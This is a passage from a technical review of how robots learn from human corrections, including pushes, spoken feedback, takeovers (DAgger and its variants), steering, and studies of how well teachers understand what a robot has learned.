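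The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. In a simulated grid world, the researchers compared FLEX with simpler ways of editing features, all using the language model GPT-4o. They scored each method's path from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). When a task needed all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99. A method that could only add features scored 0.69, one that could only remove them from a long list scored 0.83, and asking GPT-4o for the whole new list at once scored 0.78.

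A correction can seem to work and still leave the features wrong. For example, an arm that has learned to avoid only the laptop looks correct until someone puts a phone on the desk. The researchers tested this with a simulated arm that carried coffee, a candle or a bowling ball. They gave it five corrections in a row and changed the surrounding objects after each one, which exposed new mistakes.

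FLEX learned the desired reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well. The other methods needed more corrections, and their performance got worse as further corrections led them to add irrelevant features or fit the latest scene too closely.

Twelve people then typed their own corrections for FLEX and two of the simpler methods. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both for understanding their intentions. They also rated it better at avoiding unintended consequences, but this difference was significant only against the method limited to adding features.

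Unlike an owner, the participants saw both the robot's current path in simulation and the path they were supposed to teach at every stage, so they could spot each new mistake immediately. The researchers did not run the full teaching loop on a physical robot, partly because some of the simpler methods produced erratic movements. They did find that FLEX could learn from the participants' words combined with expert demonstrations on a real arm.

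FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but not for unusual ones. It also uses the owner's words only to decide which features matter, so if the owner says "stay even further away from the laptop", it ignores the request for a larger weight.

### Corrections that carry over to new scenes

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction in words into actions. These models have no list of features to edit. One alternative is to leave the network unchanged and add a separate program that chooses among the actions it proposes.

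Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, build this program from a brief takeover and a spoken or written reason, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model turns the correction into a cost with two main parts. The gate determines when the correction applies, in this case while the robot is placing the mug. The correction term measures how badly the robot is violating it, here by how far the mug tilts. A further term rewards progress on the task:

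cost = gate × (correction term + λ × task term)

The gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the importance of making progress. When the cost shows that the old mistake is about to recur, the robot's network generates several short sequences of actions. The program predicts the result of each and picks the sequence with the lowest cost.

Before using a new cost, the program checks it against the recording. The cost must be higher just before the person intervened than while they were fixing the problem, and high enough to trigger the program before the intervention. If either check fails, the vision-language model revises the cost. After a set number of attempts, though, the program keeps the last version even if it failed, so an owner would need a warning that the lesson may be unreliable.

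In three simulated kitchen tasks, the researchers gave five to eight corrections per task and tested the robot in the original scene, with the objects moved, and in new kitchens. Retraining the network on the same corrections helped only in the original scene. The new method significantly outperformed the alternatives in both kinds of changed scene. In one coffee-mug task, it succeeded in 84% of 25 test scenes after eight corrections, while retraining reached 28% with at least eight corrections.

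On a physical robot, with three to six corrections for each of three tasks, average progress through the tasks was 61.0% with this method and 35.1% with the next-best method. The method also learned from a single correction to avoid a coffee machine's steam handle. When the researchers steered a simulated robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, the program prevented a collision every time. Ten successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 69%, and the test did not measure how often the program would intervene unnecessarily.

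### Worded feedback needs training too

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *RoboThink* that adding a correction to the instruction that a vision-language-action model already receives can do harm. They added a small, unknown error to every movement of a simulated robot, so that its hand drifted off course. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, watched the robot and described how to compensate, with advice such as "push right, slightly".

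The robot's policy was a world action model, which builds on a video generator and uses what the generator has learned about how scenes unfold to help choose actions. It could already follow task instructions but had never learned what advice about movement meant.

| Condition | Success with a random drift |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 42% |
| Feedback added to the untrained policy's instruction | 16% |
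| Feedback to a policy trained to use it | 84% |

Zhang and colleagues trained the part of the policy that produces actions to take feedback as an input separate from the task instruction. They used 840 practice runs, in which the agent estimated the drift and the program adjusted the robot's actions to match. In about half the training examples, they replaced the feedback with advice for a different drift and changed the target action accordingly. The same situation therefore appeared with different advice and different correct actions, so the policy could not learn to ignore the advice. They tested the policy on nine tasks left out of this feedback training.

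The policy also struggled when a correction changed the goal halfway through a run. If the robot had already started on the wrong task, it completed the corrected one in only 7% of runs, because its training had not prepared it to start from partway through another task. When the robot retraced its movements before following the new instruction, it completed misheard or changed requests in 91% to 100% of runs.

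The feedback came from an AI agent that could compare the robot's commands with its actual movements, and a program put the agent's comments into standard phrases. An owner who says "careful, not like that" gives the policy much less information. The experiments therefore show that a policy can learn to use precise verbal feedback, but they don't show that it will be able to use the corrections people naturally give.

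RoboThink's feedback also does not change the policy's stored weights. Even if the arm perfectly follows the owner's advice to keep further right, it will need the same advice on the next run.

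## Teaching by taking over control

When pushes and spoken advice fail, the robot arm's owner can take the controls and steer the mug around the laptop. This way of teaching grew out of learning from demonstrations and addresses one of its main weaknesses.

### Why copying demonstrations breaks down

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to choose the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. Suppose the owner demonstrates the detour 20 times, always keeping the mug about 20 centimetres from the laptop. The trained arm then makes a small error that brings the mug within 10 centimetres. No demonstration shows what to do there, so the next action is likely to be worse and may lead to a situation even less like the demonstrations. Researchers call this problem compounding errors.

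Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy has a probability ε of choosing a different action from the demonstrator in situations that the demonstrator visits. Then

robot's total cost ≤ demonstrator's total cost + T²ε

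The square appears because a longer task gives the robot more chances to make a mistake and more steps to spend off course afterwards.

### Collecting the teacher's actions where the robot goes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The teacher demonstrates the task, and the program trains a first policy.
2. The robot runs this policy and gets into situations that the teacher never demonstrated.
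3. The teacher gives the action they would have taken in each of those situations.
4. The program adds the answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4, the program keeps the policy that did best in tests.

The policy now learns from the situations it actually reaches. If ε is its error rate in those situations, the limit becomes

robot's total cost ≤ demonstrator's total cost + uTε

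Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher driving the arm could always undo a mistake within five steps, u would be at most 5.

Suppose the arm chooses ten actions a second and ε is 0.001. The table shows how many extra steps go wrong. The second column assumes the worst case for a copied policy, in which every step after the first mistake is wrong.

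| Task length | One mistake ruins the rest | Copying limit, T²ε | Linear limit, uTε with u = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 steps (30 seconds) | 41 | 90 | 1.5 |
| 600 steps (1 minute) | 149 | 360 | 3 |

Doubling the task length quadruples the copying limit but only doubles the linear one. The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because the same ε is harder to achieve across the varied situations that a robot gets itself into. The advantage disappears when mistakes are irreversible, such as spilling coffee into a keyboard, because u can then be as large as T.

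Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger finds a policy within a constant of the linear limit, however long the task is. The proof assumes plentiful data in each round, a convex training objective (which neural networks generally don't have), and a number of rounds that grows roughly with uT. In practice, far fewer rounds can be enough. In a kart-racing game on a track floating in space, a kart trained only on a person's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help because they were so similar. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

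The limit for copying can also be too optimistic for robots. It assumes that the policy usually chooses exactly the demonstrator's action, which is possible when the options are "left" and "right" but not when the action is a joint angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with task length, even if small disturbances would die out. The result covers policies that always choose the same action in the same situation and change it smoothly as the situation changes.

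These conditions don't apply to many current robots. Some commit to a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, before looking again. Others use a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and gradually removes the noise until an action remains. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, diffusion policies drifted less than a simple copied policy, and chunks reduced the drift further. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations can also prevent the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies changes to how the robot acts and how people collect the data, since a better learning program alone cannot remove the exponential growth.

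### Letting the person decide when to step in

DAgger is demanding for a human teacher. In its basic form, the person has to say how they would steer while the robot is steering, so they never feel the effect of their own actions. In another form, a weighted coin toss determines at every step whether the robot carries out the person's action or its own. This can feel to the person like a delay in the controls. People tend to over-correct when controls lag, and the program then records the over-corrections as the right answers.

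Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, let the person decide instead. Their human-gated version works like this:

1. The person watches the robot carry out the task.
2. When the robot gets into a situation that the person considers unsafe, they take over.
3. They steer it back to safety with full control, while the program records what the robot senses and what the person does.
4. They hand control back.
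5. After several runs, the program adds the takeovers to the earlier data, retrains the policy and starts again.

Kelly and colleagues tested the human-gated method on a real car that had to weave between stationary vehicles, which were simulated for safety. All the policies started from 10,000 recorded actions, and each method then added more over five rounds. In about a kilometre of driving, the copied policy hit one obstacle and left the road six times. The DAgger policy hit one obstacle and left the road once, and the human-gated policy did neither. The researchers caution that they had too little driving data for firm conclusions.

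The moments when people take over can also help predict when a policy will make mistakes. In this system the policy was a group of neural networks. The program recorded how much they disagreed at each takeover and set a threshold at the average for the last quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, the finished policy collided about 12 times as often when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started below it, so high disagreement could trigger a warning before a mistake.

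Human gating has become a common way to collect corrections, and one study of chair assembly used it. But it loses part of DAgger's protection, because the person gives answers only where they notice a problem, not for every situation the robot reaches, as in DAgger. Kelly and colleagues also rule it out for tasks in which people can't spot danger and react quickly.

### What robot companies report

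Robot companies now combine takeovers with reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from how well its own attempts turn out. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe how the company Physical Intelligence trains a vision-language-action model in this way:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert operator sometimes takes over.
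2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The program uses these predictions to estimate each action's advantage over the robot's usual behaviour, and labels the action "positive" or "negative".
4. The policy trains on all the actions with their labels. When the robot later works alone, the program asks it for "positive" actions.

The program labels every human correction "positive", whatever its estimated advantage. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) does the same with humanoid robots for retail. This labeling assumes that experts always correct well. But Amin and colleagues themselves call takeovers disruptive and say that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. They use corrections mainly to remove large mistakes and rely on the robot's own practice to improve finer qualities such as speed.

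The trained robots made espresso for 13 hours, folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours and assembled boxes for a factory. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number of successes per hour. The method combined takeovers with practice, so these results don't show how much the takeovers contributed.

AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, has applied the idea to a fleet. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. All the robots shared one policy, which the program updated from their attempts and occasional human takeovers, then sent back to every robot. The average success rate reached 95%, typically after a few hours of practice. In *SteerUMI* (2026), people collect corrections with separate devices, and the policy improves without any runs on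 a physical robot.

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes how Siemens taught two robot arms to pick up a transparent bag of accessories and tuck it into a box. The final success rate fell short of expectations. The team had recorded 2,535 runs, including 242 that showed how to recover from a failure. Operators staged these failures by steering the robot into trouble themselves. The team later suspected that the staged failures did not match the robot's real ones, and recommended that operators instead interrupt the robot and take over during its own runs.

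Many of the failures happened because the cameras had a poor view of the bag and its contents, and more takeovers might not have fixed those failures. Kelly and colleagues point out that a human teacher has information the policy lacks. If the owner of the mug arm moves the mug aside because a cat outside the cameras' view is about to jump onto the desk, the recording contains a swerve with no visible cause.

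In these projects, the robot is mostly taken over by trained operators, often with virtual-reality or motion-capture equipment, so the results are a poor guide to what an ordinary person could teach a robot at home.

### Treating corrections as imperfect

If even experts correct unevenly, a program should not copy every correction equally closely. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, measured this unevenness at AgiBot while an operator helped a robot plug in a phone charger. Corrections varied about three times as much for the least consistent joint as for the most consistent one.

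BEE leaves the large vision-language-action model unchanged and trains a small policy that adjusts the actions it proposes. A separate correction model predicts how a person would change each proposal, with an average change and a spread σ for each joint or other part of the action. The small policy then looks for actions that earn a high reward while limiting

average over all parts of (robot's action − predicted human action)² / σ²

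Suppose two joints are each 2 degrees away from the predicted human action. People correct the first joint consistently, with a spread of 1 degree, so it adds (2/1)² = 4 to the sum. The second has a spread of 3 degrees, so it adds (2/3)² = 0.44. The same departure counts nine times as much for the joint that people correct more consistently, which gives the robot more freedom to experiment with the other one.

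Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with two other ways to improve the same starting policies. RLT also learns from takeovers but treats all parts of a correction alike. DSRL searches for better actions without using takeovers. Every method had 90 runs per task on the real robot and 45 in simulation.

| Task | Starting policy | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
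| Hang up a snack packet | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Align a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Place a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

The differences are large for 60 test trials per task, but the charger and cloth figures cover only the final, delicate phase of the task. RLT also reached 96.7% on the charger when it had about three times as much data, so part of BEE's advantage is that it learns from less. Zhao and colleagues leave corrections from several operators to future work, though a robot shared by a family would receive corrections from several people.

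Taking over a humanoid robot is messier, because the operator has to match the posture of a whole body and two hands. *ROVE* (2026), from the robotics division of the carmaker XPENG, divides each run with a takeover into three stages. In the first, the robot works alone until it is close to failing. In the second, the operator takes over and spends a while adapting, often hesitating or pulling the hand back. The recovery begins in the third.

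In XPENG's tests, human-gated DAgger copied all of the operator's actions, including hesitation. The resulting policy was often hesitant and did worse on both tasks than the policy it started from.

ROVE places the penalty for failure at the end of the adapting stage, so the fumbling counts as part of the failure. It also evaluates actions against an optimistic estimate of what is achievable. Suppose each step costs 1 point, and an operator has rescued the robot from the same position twice, once in 20 steps and once in 100. The average score is −60, so a 50-step rescue would score above average. ROVE gives more weight to the better outcome. If outcomes above the estimate have a weight of 0.9 and those below it 0.1, the estimate is −28, and the 50-step rescue no longer looks worth imitating.

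Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, success rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. The evidence for where to place the penalty is weaker. Moving it to the start of the takeover lowered whiteboard success to 50%, but that test also changed another setting, which had lowered success to 65% on its own. The remaining difference is 13 successes against 10, out of 20 trials each.

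### What a takeover changes later

When the owner steers the mug around the laptop in the human-gated method, the coffee arrives safely but the policy stays the same, even though the correction seems to have worked. The policy changes when the program retrains it, perhaps that night, and the owner sees the result only when the arm next works at a similar desk.

Training a neural network to steer around a laptop can also alter how it grasps a mug or sets one down, because it uses many of the same weights to compute all its actions. When Zhao and colleagues trained the charger policy with DAgger, each takeover helped with the run in progress, but learning from the takeovers reduced the policy's success rate from 90.0% to 63.3%. This was one task with one starting policy, so it doesn't show how often such damage occurs.

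Designers can limit how far the effects of teaching spread, although the two precautions described here don't show the teacher what has changed. BEE leaves the large model unchanged, and in the charger task its small policy can adjust only the seven joints of one arm. Amin and colleagues retrain from the original general model in each round, using all the data collected for the task, because training each version from the previous one risked gradual drift.

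If the mug arm were part of a fleet that shared a policy, as AgiBot's robots do, a correction made in one kitchen could also change how the arm in another kitchen moves. An owner who had taught nothing for a week might find that their arm now takes a different route.

### Late takeovers and inconsistent teachers

The timing of a takeover determines what the robot can learn from it. An owner who takes over as the arm sets off records the whole detour around the laptop, while one who waits until the mug is above the keyboard records only how to get away from the laptop. The human-gated program doesn't record the robot's own actions before the takeover as mistakes, so after a late takeover the arm may learn to cross the edge of the laptop and then swerve off it. Taking over very early also has a drawback, because the owner never finds out whether the arm would have corrected itself.

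Reinforcement learning can help with late takeovers by lowering the value of the actions that led up to them, but only if the program correctly identifies where the trouble began.

Inconsistent teachers cause a different problem. Suppose one member of the household always steers 30 centimetres to the left of the laptop's centre and another always steers 30 centimetres to the right. A simple policy trained to minimize average squared error will steer to the midpoint, directly over the laptop, although nobody steered there. A diffusion policy can learn both routes and choose one. BEE's correction model would estimate a wide spread and loosen its constraint, but still centre it on the laptop.

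### Steering without teaching

Sometimes a person wants to change only the current run. Steering does this by guiding the robot without changing its policy, as the spoken advice in RoboThink did. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets the user steer without special controls, by drawing a line on the camera picture, marking a point or giving a rough direction such as "left".

A small model turns this hint into a draft sequence of movements, and the robot's own policy refines the draft. In its basic form, the program mixes the draft with random noise,

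noisy draft = (1 − γ) × draft + γ × noise

and the policy then removes the noise, as a diffusion policy normally does. If γ is 0, the robot follows the draft exactly. If γ is 1, nothing of the draft remains and the robot does what it would have done anyway. The program raises γ with each new chunk of movement, so control passes gradually from the person back to the policy.

The researchers tested steering on a robot that could put bread into a pot or into either slot of a toaster. The language instruction was the same for all three destinations, so only the hints showed which one the user wanted. With the policy π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, average progress through the task was 59.6% without steering and 72.4% to 89.8% with it.

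Steering a robot can look just like teaching it, but the robot learns from steered runs only if the system saves them and trains on them. An owner might draw a line around the laptop every morning for a month and see the arm follow it every time. If the system hasn't trained on those runs, the arm will still go straight across the laptop on the first morning the owner doesn't draw a line. The owner therefore needs to know what the system does with steered runs.

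Zou and colleagues also retrained π0.5 on steered runs for two or three rounds, which raised its average success on three tasks by 15.5% and reduced the average number of times people had to steer per run from 2.86 to 1.60. But training on 20 randomly chosen successful runs made the robot's movements more jittery, because people's steering had included wobbles and repeated grasps. Training on 20 runs that resembled expert demonstrations and did not take too long gave better results on all three tasks.

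### Why fewer takeovers can mislead

The number of interventions depends on the person as well as the robot, though developers often treat a falling number as a sign of progress, and an owner would probably do the same. Zou and colleagues gave six newcomers a five-minute introduction and compared them with experienced users on the same bread task with the same policy. Both groups made similar progress, but the experienced users intervened less often because they could see failures coming.

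Inattention can also lower the intervention rate. Suppose the arm crosses the laptop in 10 of 50 runs each week. The owner watches closely in the first week and stops it 9 times, but is on the phone in the second week and stops it 4 times. The intervention rate falls from 18% to 8% even though the arm behaves the same, and the program gets fewer examples to learn from.

The operator controlled the robot for 7.8% of the time during the DAgger training that damaged the charger policy, and for 12.2% of the time during training with BEE, which reached 100% success. The two rates are not directly comparable because the methods divided their practice runs differently, but a low rate of operator control did not guarantee a good policy.

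Zhao and colleagues therefore switched off takeovers when they measured success. The owner of the mug arm could run a similar test before and after each update, using an empty mug, an old keyboard and the same few desks, and letting the arm finish its runs.

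## Why teaching fails outside the laboratory, and how far teachers misjudge the result

Test runs before and after an update show an owner what the arm does. Measuring how badly the owner misjudged the lesson also requires a record of what the owner expected. Researchers have tried several ways to do this, but most capture only part of the difference between what the owner expected and what the arm did.

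### Measuring what a teacher believes

The most direct method is to ask people for predictions, as when the owner looks at pictures of 20 desks and says which way the mug will go. Dragan and Srinivasa used clips of an arm reaching for a bottle, and Lee and colleagues had people draw paths on a map. Both tests included situations people had not seen before. But neither robot was learning, so the results show how well people understood a fixed policy, not how well they could foresee the effect of a lesson.

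Phaijit, Sammut and Johal (2023), in *User Interface Interventions for Improving Robot Learning from Demonstration*, questioned teachers while a robot was still learning. Thirty people with no background in AI or robotics wore a headset that displayed a virtual robot arm in the room. They taught it to put light-coloured objects with edges into one bin and everything else into another. The robot used their demonstrations to build a decision tree, a branching series of questions about shape and colour.

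After five demonstrations, and again after ten, the researchers showed each teacher nine objects, one for every combination of three shapes and three colours. The teacher said yes or no to whether the robot could now sort each object correctly. Some teachers could see the decision tree as it grew. Others saw a label on each object showing whether they had already demonstrated one like it. A control group saw neither.

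The researchers scored the answers with the F1 score, which is 1 when every answer is right:

F1 = 2 × correct "yes" answers / (2 × correct "yes" answers + wrong "yes" answers + wrong "no" answers)

They scored the robot's sorting in the same way.

| Measure | No display | Decision tree | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' answers about the robot (F1) | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Robot's sorting after nine demonstrations (F1) | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
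| Demonstrations until the robot sorted everything | 14.3 | 8.7 | 9.0 |

Both displays were significantly better than no display on all three measures, but the advantage in the first row is hard to interpret. By the time of the second test, most robots in the display groups had finished learning, so a teacher could score 1 by answering "yes" nine times. Teachers without a display were judging robots that still made mistakes. Teachers who overestimate a robot can also score well. If a robot can sort six of the nine objects, a teacher who says "yes" to all nine gets 12 / (12 + 3) = 0.8, slightly above the average of the control group.

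The test covers only the robot's current policy, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the teacher knows what the next demonstration will change. A "no" is also less informative for an arm carrying a mug than for a robot with two bins, because an arm that fails to go around the laptop could do many other things.

*Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) compared what teachers meant to teach with what the robot learned. In the study, 150 people recruited online taught a virtual robot, RiddleBot, a puzzle like sudoku with coloured tokens of different shapes and sizes. In each of up to 25 lessons, the teacher showed the robot three tokens and typed their intention in at most ten words. The robot learned only from the tokens, by fixed rules. For example, three tokens of different colours taught it the concept "unique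 colours".

A language model matched the typed intention to the concepts the robot could learn, and a program calculated

mismatch = 1 − (concepts both intended and learned) / (concepts learned)

If the robot learned nothing, the program set the mismatch to 1. If the mug arm's owner intends to teach "avoid the laptop" and the arm learns both that and "keep left", the mismatch is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

The formula detects concepts the robot learned unintentionally, but not intended concepts it failed to learn. In one of the paper's examples, the teacher intends to teach unique shapes and unique colours, but the robot learns only unique colours. The formula divides by the number of concepts the robot learned, which gives 1 − 1/1 = 0, a perfect match. The paper lists the mismatch as 0.5, which is the result of dividing by the number of intended concepts instead. That version detects missing concepts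 but not unintended ones.

One group of 50 teachers received feedback based on the mismatch, another heard only whether the robot had learned something, and a third got neither message. All of them saw the robot attempt the puzzle after every fifth lesson. The robots learned 10.5 of 13 concepts with mismatch feedback, 9.5 with the simpler message and 8.9 with neither. Mismatch feedback was clearly better than no feedback (p = 0.003), but its advantage over the simpler message was barely significant, and only in a one-sided test.

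Teachers who received mismatch feedback did not feel they understood the robot any better. On a five-point scale, they rated the correctness of their mental model at 2.1, compared with 2.2 and 2.3 in the other groups. Perhaps the feedback only steered them away from lessons that weren't working. Their intentions also can't be treated as forecasts, since a teacher can intend a lesson while doubting that it will work.

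A third approach is to ask for an overall estimate. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) asked 34 viewers of a cleaning robot and a robot arm to rate, in percent, how much each had learned. This is quick, but an owner who correctly says the arm has learned 70% of its task could still be wrong about which desks belong to the other 30%. The study also asked what people thought the robots were trying to do. In an earlier round of interviews, some viewers thought a character crossing a frozen lake wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward function did not include safety.

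| Source | Question to the teacher | What the answer tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dragan and Srinivasa | Which movement will the robot make? | Future runs of a policy that does not change |
| Phaijit and colleagues | Can the robot sort this object now? | Present state, object by object |
| Richter and colleagues | What are you trying to teach? | The lesson just given |
| Hilpert and colleagues | How much has the robot learned? | Present state, overall |
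| Losey and colleagues | Did the robot wrongly change anything? | Changes the teacher noticed |

None of these methods fully measures the gap. That would require teachers to give a signal, then predict how the updated robot would behave in scenes they had not seen it handle, before watching it in those scenes.

Teachers already run simpler tests. Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan (2021), in *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning*, watched ten people teach a learner to build walls from coloured blocks, with a researcher playing the robot. One participant built a wall and asked, "Is this a wall?" Another showed several different walls to help the learner generalize. Someone who naturally asks such questions might also be willing to make a forecast if the robot's interface included a prompt for one.

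### When the robot learns

The scale that Dallas and colleagues use to sort teaching systems has four main levels of what they call coupling, the link between teaching and updates. Suppose the owner corrects the mug arm at breakfast:

| Level | When the policy changes | What the owner would see |
|---|---|---|
| No coupling | Never | The old route, however responsive the arm seemed |
| Singular | Once, after the session | The old route all morning and perhaps a new one tomorrow |
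| Iterative | At intervals, such as after each run | Perhaps a new route with the next mug |
| Step | Continuously | Perhaps a change during the same run |

Hybrid systems combine levels. Dallas and colleagues place each robot on the scale twice, once by when its policy changes and once by when the teacher can first see a change. The two placements can differ even when the robot learns continuously.

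Suppose the arm starts with a weight of 0 on time above the laptop, and each correction lowers it by 0.04. The detour is 0.3 metres longer and the crossing takes two seconds, so the arm switches routes only when the weight falls below −0.15. After three corrections, the weight is −0.12 and the arm still crosses the laptop. The fourth takes it to −0.16, and the arm goes around. It looks to the owner as though the first three corrections failed and the fourth worked, but all four lowered the weight equally. If the owner happened to push harder the fourth time, they may conclude that the arm responds only to hard pushes.

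Dallas and colleagues applied the scale to their 20 papers, chosen from the 195 references in Baraka and colleagues' article. In studies where the robot updated only after the session, teachers often gave redundant or overly cautious demonstrations because they couldn't see what the robot still needed to learn. Results generally improved when the robot asked questions or requested particular demonstrations. None of the papers used pure step coupling, though one came close with a robot whose gaze made it appear to learn continuously when it wasn't learning at all.

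That robot comes from *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them* (Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues, 2014), in which 59 people with little or no experience of robots taught a humanoid eight everyday actions, such as cleaning a window with a sponge. The researchers told participants that the robot would try to copy them, but had decided in advance, for each action, whether it would copy the whole movement or only put the object in the right final place. People could repeat a demonstration as often as they liked, but the robot never switched between the two. Even so, its feedback influenced how they demonstrated the actions.

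In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), people guided a robot arm by hand to teach it to move objects, but the researchers had secretly programmed all its movements beforehand. Participants could repeat a practice task until they were confident that they could program the robot and that it did what they had programmed. An owner's confidence after a few good runs is therefore weak evidence that the lessons caused those runs.

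The appearance of learning can also be useful. In one study that Dallas and colleagues reviewed, a robot moved to a new position between demonstrations, which made it look as though it was learning as it went. It updated only after the demonstrations ended, but the people teaching it cared more about giving varied demonstrations, and it performed better. A designer could get the same benefit honestly by having the robot explain that it is moving to see a new situation.

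Dallas and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and say they did not intend it as a systematic review. The 20 studies used different robots, tasks and teaching signals, any of which could explain the differences they attribute to timing. They also classified what teachers perceived based on how each robot displayed its updates, which may not match what the teachers believed.

### How teachers react to mistakes

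People teach a robot differently when it makes mistakes. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, showed 62 online participants six videos of a robot arm making a salad. The arm added the right ingredient in two videos, and in the other four it poured from an empty cup, failed to grip the tomatoes, spilled onion beside the bowl or added dishwasher pods. After each video, participants marked the part they wanted to comment on and gave at least one piece of feedback.

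Thirty-two of them had to give either a grade ("good" or "bad") or an instruction such as "move to left". They usually graded successful runs and gave instructions after mistakes. When the robot made a mistake, they also marked shorter parts of the video and spent longer on their feedback. The other 30 typed whatever they liked. Their comments were longer after mistakes and tended to cover shorter parts of the video, but took no longer to write.

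A program could therefore learn much more from a failure than from a success. If the robot arm carrying the mug goes around the laptop but tilts the mug on the way, rating the whole run "good" may reinforce the tilt as well as the detour.

The dishwasher pods were an exception. People rated this mistake the worst of the four, but used "bad" more often for it than for the others. One participant explained that the robot's problem was "not knowing a concept", which movement instructions could not fix. Others who typed their comments named the mistake without saying how to correct it. A few offered encouragement after a failure, such as "you'll get it next time". A program that judges comments by tone might count that encouragement as praise.

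These people watched recordings of a robot that never responded to them, so the study shows how they react to individual mistakes, but not what they would do after correcting the same mistake five times without success.

A robot's mistakes also affect its teacher's trust. *Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors*, a University of Waterloo thesis, describes an experiment in which 139 people taught trainee robots to prepare food. Big mistakes damaged trust more than small ones, but even a small mistake could damage it badly. People's opinions of the robots rose as the robots improved. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier work in which an incompetent robot also reduced people's trust in their own teaching. An owner who loses that trust might stop giving lessons that are working,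 as the owner in the example could have done after the third correction.

### Teaching the same robot for several weeks

Most experiments on robot teaching last a single session. *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023) followed 60 students through five sessions each, over an average of about 25 days. In every session, the students taught a robot called Fetch the names of five household objects by placing them on a table, typing their names and saving pictures. They then tested the robot by asking it to point to objects from that session or earlier ones.

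The researchers gave the robot one of three learning programs. The first trained only on the new objects, and the researchers expected it to forget the old ones. The second stored a compact summary of each object's appearance, and new lessons did not change those summaries. The third kept every picture and retrained on all of them after each lesson.

| Learning program | Accuracy, session 1 | Accuracy, session 2 | Accuracy, session 5 | Average trust (1 to 5) |
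|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects only | about 50% | about 30% | about 25% | 1.9 |
| Stored summaries | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | 2.9 |
| All pictures | about 60% | about 60% | about 45% | 2.7 |

Trust in the forgetful program fell significantly after the first session. Trust in the other two fell less, but even they were right only about half the time. Similar programs had been right more than 90% of the time on pictures that researchers had collected systematically.

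One likely reason for the difference is that the students saved only four or five pictures of each object on average. Another is how they named the objects. *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (Ayub, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) examined the teaching of 40 students, who appear to be largely the same people as in two of the three groups above. Between them, the students used three names for an apple and 14 for a red cup, and one called the stapler "The Better Robot". Ten used the same name for at least two objects, and seven gave one object more than one name.

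Experience with robot programming did not lead to more accurate robots. When the forgetful program began to fail, experienced students saved more pictures of each new object, about 11 in the last session compared with 3 for the others. But the robot was failing because it had forgotten the old objects, and extra pictures of new ones could not help it recognize the old ones again.

Reteaching the old objects would have addressed the problem directly, and the researchers' instructions did not rule it out, but only 6 of the 40 students did it. The paper's discussion gives the figure as 45%, apparently by mistake, since that is the share who retaught objects from the current session.

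The students rated the workload as low throughout, at about 27 out of 100, whichever program they taught. That is encouraging, but they were all between 18 and 37, and they were paid to teach for less than half an hour at a time in a quiet laboratory. The results provide little evidence about whether an older person would put up with a robot that forgets while they are making dinner.

### What goes wrong in homes and workplaces

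Suppose the owner teaches the arm on Monday to go around the laptop, and on Thursday it carries coffee over the keyboard again. The owner will probably think the lesson failed or that the arm forgot it. Those are only two of the possible explanations, and each calls for a different response.

| Possible cause | What else the owner might notice | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The scene has changed | The arm still goes around at Monday's desk | Put everything back as it was |
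| Someone else has taught the arm | The route changes after another person uses it | Look at a record of who taught what |
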